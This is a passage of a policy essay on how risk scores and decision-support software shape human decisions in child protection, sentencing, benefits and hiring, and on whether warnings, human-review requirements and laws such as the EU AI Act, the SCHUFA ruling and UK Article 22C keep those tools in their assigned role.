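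Seeing apparent errors probably also helps staff discount a tool. The caseworkers could not know during the meeting whether the score was wrong, since that depended on whether the authorities would remove the child two years later. They doubted it because they could see that it took no account of an injury they had just read about. Someone reading a nursing-home estimate or a face match sees no such obvious gap.

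The clearest pattern is that a tool's influence varied with what happened if staff did nothing. Tools had little or moderate influence in Douglas County and Dane County, where a result triggered no action. They had more influence where a high score led to an investigation by default, and the most at naviHealth, where staff had to answer for missing the estimate. Five settings in different professions can't prove that this is the cause. An agency could test it cheaply by showing the mandatory label on a random half of qualifying reports and only the score on the rest.

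### Whether a small role stays small

Most of this research covers a tool's early years, and the caseworkers in the benefits office also checked their scores at first. The newer staff in Allegheny had never made these decisions without the tool, and as veterans leave, staff like them will become the majority. In Cheng and Chouldechova's figures for 2019, after the county had corrected the fault, each additional point on the score was associated with a 1.9 percentage point higher chance of an investigation, compared with 1.2 in the period up to July 2018. Over the whole scale, that is a difference of 36 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, instead of 23.

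This may mean that staff had begun to rely on the tool. But the scores had also become more accurate, so they would have matched what staff read in the records more closely even if nobody had looked at the scores. The county had also introduced the second version of the tool in late 2018. A comparison group without the score would help to separate these explanations, but none of the studies of Allegheny had one.

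An agency that lets researchers film its meetings or publishes faults in its own software is probably one where staff can openly disagree with a score. Cases from such agencies are therefore no more typical than the ones that end in lawsuits, but they do show that a score does not always end up making the decision.

### When ignoring a tool does harm

The caseworkers' objections to the scores were often sensible, but an agency that disregards a useful score also makes avoidable mistakes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment in child protection and found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. Workers without the score may have relied more on stereotypes. Haim and Vaithianathan report that hospital records from the same experiment also showed fewer injuries. If that result holds up elsewhere, a team that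 looks at the score and then carries on as before is missing a chance to prevent injuries to children.

The finding doesn't fit well with the Colorado films, in which scores changed almost nothing. The workers in the experiment may have paid more attention to the score than those in the films did. A score may also affect more than the decision to investigate. For instance, workers might use it to choose which questions to ask the family, and a researcher who counts changed decisions would miss that.

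Inattention to a tool can also hide its faults. Allegheny's hotline staff corrected for many wrong scores, but for a long time they did not know anything was broken. Staff who expect odd scores have no reason to report them. The county could have found the problem sooner if workers had recorded their disagreements and someone had looked for patterns, such as families with thick files and low scores.

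Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies. Staff may end up disregarding a tool that only gives advice, but an agency that wants the tool to have an effect may have to enforce its use. They suggest that agencies could investigate every case with a high score by default, unless the team writes down its reasons for deciding otherwise. They think the group discussion would keep the score from dominating the decision. It might, but staff would have to justify their decisions only when they departed from the score, and the same rule discouraged disagreement in the benefits office.

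A rule in the other direction would carry less risk for the family. Before closing a report with a very high score, a team could ask a second team to read the file without seeing the number. The second team would make its own judgement, and the first wouldn't have to defend itself against a score. In Allegheny this would take a lot of staff time, because 26% of the children in the corrected data fell into the mandatory group. An agency could start with reports that score 20, the level at which one of the Colorado teams changed its mind.

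## What written purposes, warnings and laws can do about a tool's role

The caseworkers in Douglas County mostly set their scores aside, despite the county's instructions. Courts and legislatures still rely heavily on documents to keep tools in their assigned roles. They require a statement of purpose or a printed warning, or make a rule that a person must decide. It isn't obvious that reading any of these changes how people treat a score.

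### The warning in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge received a report that included Loomis's results from COMPAS, the corrections department's risk questionnaire, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The report also carried a warning that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether somebody goes to prison.

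The prosecutor cited the scores as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools' results, and imposed a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

Loomis appealed, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report that contains a score has to list these limits along with five cautions:

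- The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders don't know how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

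The limits are hard to apply. The court listed diverting low-risk offenders from prison among the proper uses of a score. But a judge who grants probation because of a low score has used the score to decide whether someone goes to prison.

"Determinative" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the score must not be the only reason for the sentence, so a judge who is evenly torn could still let it decide. Or it could mean that the sentence must be the same as it would have been without the score, so the score can never change the sentence. The court relied on both readings, citing the other reasons for the sentence and the judge's statement that he would have imposed the same one anyway. He made that statement after Loomis had challenged him, and nobody can check it.

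Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who wants to avoid an appeal could therefore read the score and leave it out of his reasons. The printed warning hadn't kept the score out of this judge's stated reasons, but the court counted it in his favour because it showed that he had known the score's limits.

### What people do after reading a caution

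Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's remedy in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. People also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings into plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

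Warnings can change a participant's estimate of risk without changing her decision. Suppose she refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%. A high score leads her to estimate 70%, and the warnings bring that down to 62%. She has taken the warnings seriously but still refuses bail. An eight-point drop would change her decision only in cases she had put between 50% and 58%.

The cautions are also the same for every defendant, so a reader who learns that the tool may overestimate minority offenders' risk doesn't know by how much, or whether it has done so for this defendant. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the advice less. But they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth, so the stronger warning didn't help them find the errors.

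The participants were not judges, and they decided about bail rather than sentences. A judge has more training and hears from lawyers who can explain why a caution matters in a given case. But she would also read the same cautions in every report for years, which probably wouldn't make them more effective.

Other kinds of text do affect decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, an article about bail in Kentucky, reports that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the prediction behind it stayed the same. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed its risk software's option to recommend releasing a detained person. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

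In both cases the text named an action, whereas Wisconsin's cautions give reasons for doubt and leave the judge to decide what to do about them. An agency that wants to reduce a tool's authority might therefore do better to remove the recommendation than to print a warning below it.

A written purpose can still be useful after something has gone wrong. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that doctors would make the decisions, which gave patients grounds to sue, though the lawsuit came too late to affect their care.

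### Human review as reassurance

Many governments go further than a warning and require a person to oversee the tool. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten documents about two controversial American risk tools, one of which is COMPAS. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must understand the tool, be free to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information.

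Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They override good advice and follow bad advice, explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and a score draws their attention to whatever it measures. He also argues that the promise of human review makes it easier for agencies to adopt poor tools. If an agency wouldn't trust a program to decide alone, and its staff can't correct the program's mistakes, adding a reviewer makes the purchase look responsible without solving the problem.

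Human review also lets an agency take credit for a tool while blaming people for its errors. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of a program that sorts job seekers, then called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, after a false face match led to a man's arrest, the police chief blamed the investigation and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although by his own estimate the software was nearly always wrong when used alone.

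The first argument is too sweeping, since Green himself acknowledges that hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. Some forms of review work better than others, so a rule that merely requires "a human" is badly drafted but could be fixed. The second argument holds even if some reviewers succeed, because agencies rarely have to show that theirs do.

Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. Risk scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, yet the court defended the score by saying it had changed nothing. This criticism of that part of the ruling is fair, but it has less force against the court's other idea, that a score may be one reason among several, because such a reason can sometimes change the outcome.

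He proposes instead that the agency justify the tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review and approve the justification. This would have stopped some bad purchases, but the imaginary benefits office might well have passed the review in its first months, and someone would have had to repeat it in the second year.

### The purpose on paper

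Much of how the European Union's AI Act regulates a tool depends on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Certain purposes, such as helping public authorities grant, reduce or revoke benefits, make a tool high-risk. Providers must test and document high-risk tools and design them so that people can oversee them.

The provider also has to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. The vendor of the fraud score could easily foresee that busy caseworkers would stop opening files. The Act therefore takes some account of how a tool is used in practice, but only as far as the provider anticipates it.

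A tool on the high-risk list can be exempt from most of the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider assesses this itself. The exemption never covers tools that profile people, so it would not help the vendor of the fraud score. It might cover a program that summarises long claim files for caseworkers. If caseworkers later read only the summaries, what the program leaves out could decide many claims, even though its documents still describe a preparatory task.

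Whoever changes a tool's purpose takes on the provider's duties if the new purpose turns a tool that wasn't high-risk into one that is. If the benefits office set up a general-purpose chat assistant to judge claims, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The housing department's case is less clear. The fraud score was already high-risk, so the department would take on the provider's duties if it had substantially modified the system, but copying scores into a spreadsheet may not count as modifying it.

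None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### The tool's influence in practice

EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. For years, a company that only supplied scores could argue that it made no decisions.

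After a bank refused somebody a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

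The court wanted to close a gap. The bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had made no decision. The applicant for social housing who tried to contest her fraud score faced the same problem.

The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. That high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show how many outcomes the score changed, since banks might have refused some of these borrowers without seeing a score.

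In the United Kingdom, some legal safeguards depend instead on how involved a person is in the decision. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C of the data protection rules has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing since 5 February 2026. People can obtain information about the decision, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. These rights don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result.

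This can leave a claimant worse off when a person takes part in the decision. If a program openly stops her rent money, she has all four rights. If a caseworker reads the file for five minutes and then follows the program, the claimant may have none of those rights under Article 22C, although the outcome and the reason for it are the same. An office might add a brief human review to protect claimants or to avoid these duties, and the review looks the same from outside in either case.

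Huq looks for a remedy in an older legal rule. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to abandon its plan to select pupils for grammar schools, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the answer. The minister had not established whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers' help.

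Huq argues that this duty, applied to AI, requires an authority that relies heavily on a recommendation to also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. The benefits office would have to find out how often high scores are wrong, even if a caseworker signs every letter. This is Huq's proposal for how courts should apply the duty, not a ruling about AI. Courts would rarely enforce it, because they mostly let the authority decide what to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Huq thinks this standard is flexible enough, but the legal scholar Paul Craig, whom he cites, questions whether it is sufficient.

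### When the user of a tool chooses its label

A legal test of how much a tool influences decisions is weaker if the organisation that uses the tool also applies the test. New York City's hiring law requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of tools that "substantially assist or replace" their discretion, and to tell candidates about those tools. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

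Suppose an employer adds up three marks out of 100 for each candidate, one from the tool, one for the interview and one for references. The three marks have equal weight, so the employer concludes that the law doesn't apply. But the interviewers give nearly everybody between 70 and 75, the references all earn between 80 and 85, and the tool's marks run from 20 to 95. Together, the other two marks can separate candidates by at most 10 points, while the tool can separate them by 75. The tool therefore largely determines who comes first, although its official weight is a third.

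The US Department of Homeland Security has reportedly used human review in a similar way. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office that sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The department listed several tools that are presumed high-impact under the memo, but classified them as not high-impact because it didn't fully rely on their output.

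If that is an accurate account of its reasoning, the department answered a different question. An output can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one. A judge who gives equal weight to a police statement and a risk score doesn't fully rely on either, but both may be principal reasons for her decision.

Froude's best example is a surveillance tower on the border that detects movement, works out whether the object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. The department says the system "merely alerts". Froude replies that the agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. This argument is convincing for the decision to send a patrol, but an arrest is a separate decision, and agents can see and question the person before making it.

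Froude, who works for an advocacy group, also makes the broader claim that nobody can act independently of an AI output after seeing it. If so, human review could never prevent a tool from being high-impact, and the memo's distinction would have no purpose. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because judges in Dane County mostly kept to their own view after seeing the printout.

### The benefits office under each test

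Each of these tests applies only to a particular place or kind of decision. If they all applied to the imaginary benefits office, they would probably give the following results.

| Test | What settles it | First months | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's limits on judges | Whether other reasons support the decision | Met | Broken |
| EU AI Act | The purpose in the vendor's documents | High-risk | High-risk |
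| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the outcome draws on the score | The score is not a decision | The score is a decision |
| UK Article 22C | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | No special safeguards | Safeguards apply |
| New York City's hiring law | Whether the score outweighs everything else | Not covered | Covered |
| US federal memo | Whether the score is a principal basis | Arguable | High-impact |

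The result under the AI Act is the same in both years because the contract hasn't changed. This helps claimants, since the vendor's duties would apply from the first day, before anyone had lost money. The tests of practice would reveal the change only if someone applied them after it had happened.

How the federal memo applies to the first months is arguable, because even then the score determined which files the caseworkers opened. The score was the main reason for investigating one person rather than another, though not for suspending a payment.

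The tests of practice can also give different results. One example is the caseworker who believes the claimant but suspends the payment to avoid having to justify departing from the score. She has studied the evidence and has the power to refuse, so the office could argue under Article 22C that a person was meaningfully involved. Under the approach in the SCHUFA ruling, the deciding fact is that the payment stopped because of the score. The SCHUFA approach fits her case better, since her judgement had no effect on the outcome.

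### Records an auditor would need

An auditor could settle some of these questions with little work. Suppose she checks the log for 200 recent suspensions from the benefits office and finds that caseworkers opened the file before pressing the button in only 12. In the other 188, they looked only at the score. She can conclude that human involvement in those 188 cases was not meaningful, even without knowing what the caseworkers would have decided on their own.

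If staff at the coastal office spent 40 minutes on each file and still nearly always agreed with the score, the auditor would need baseline judgements as well as the log and the time per case.

Override rates are an easy but unreliable check on a tool's role. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. The coastal and city offices would both fail a 10% minimum, since each overrides the score in 3% of claims. Staff could also meet the minimum by overriding scores at random.

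The reasons for overrides are more informative than their number. If 26 of 30 overrides came after the claimant had telephoned, claimants, not reviewers, were finding most of the mistakes. The auditor would also need reasons for a sample of the decisions that agreed with the score, because otherwise she would see only cases in which someone had objected.

She should ask for the history of the software's settings as well. Talbert describes a program that American disability examiners must use. They answer a fixed series of questions, and the program then produces the official explanation of their decision. In one update, the agency blocked examiners from inadvertently using a particular rule to decide a claim. If a program doesn't allow a line of reasoning, that reasoning won't appear in the file, and a court reading the file can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option.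 For the benefits office, the history would show when someone set the threshold at 80 and whether the "suspend" button was always on the first screen.

All these records have to go back far enough to show a change. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk tools to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. At the benefits office, caseworkers stopped opening most files over two years. An auditor who arrived at the end of the second year and found only six months of logs would see caseworkers opening about 10 files in every 100 throughout, with no sign that they had once opened more.
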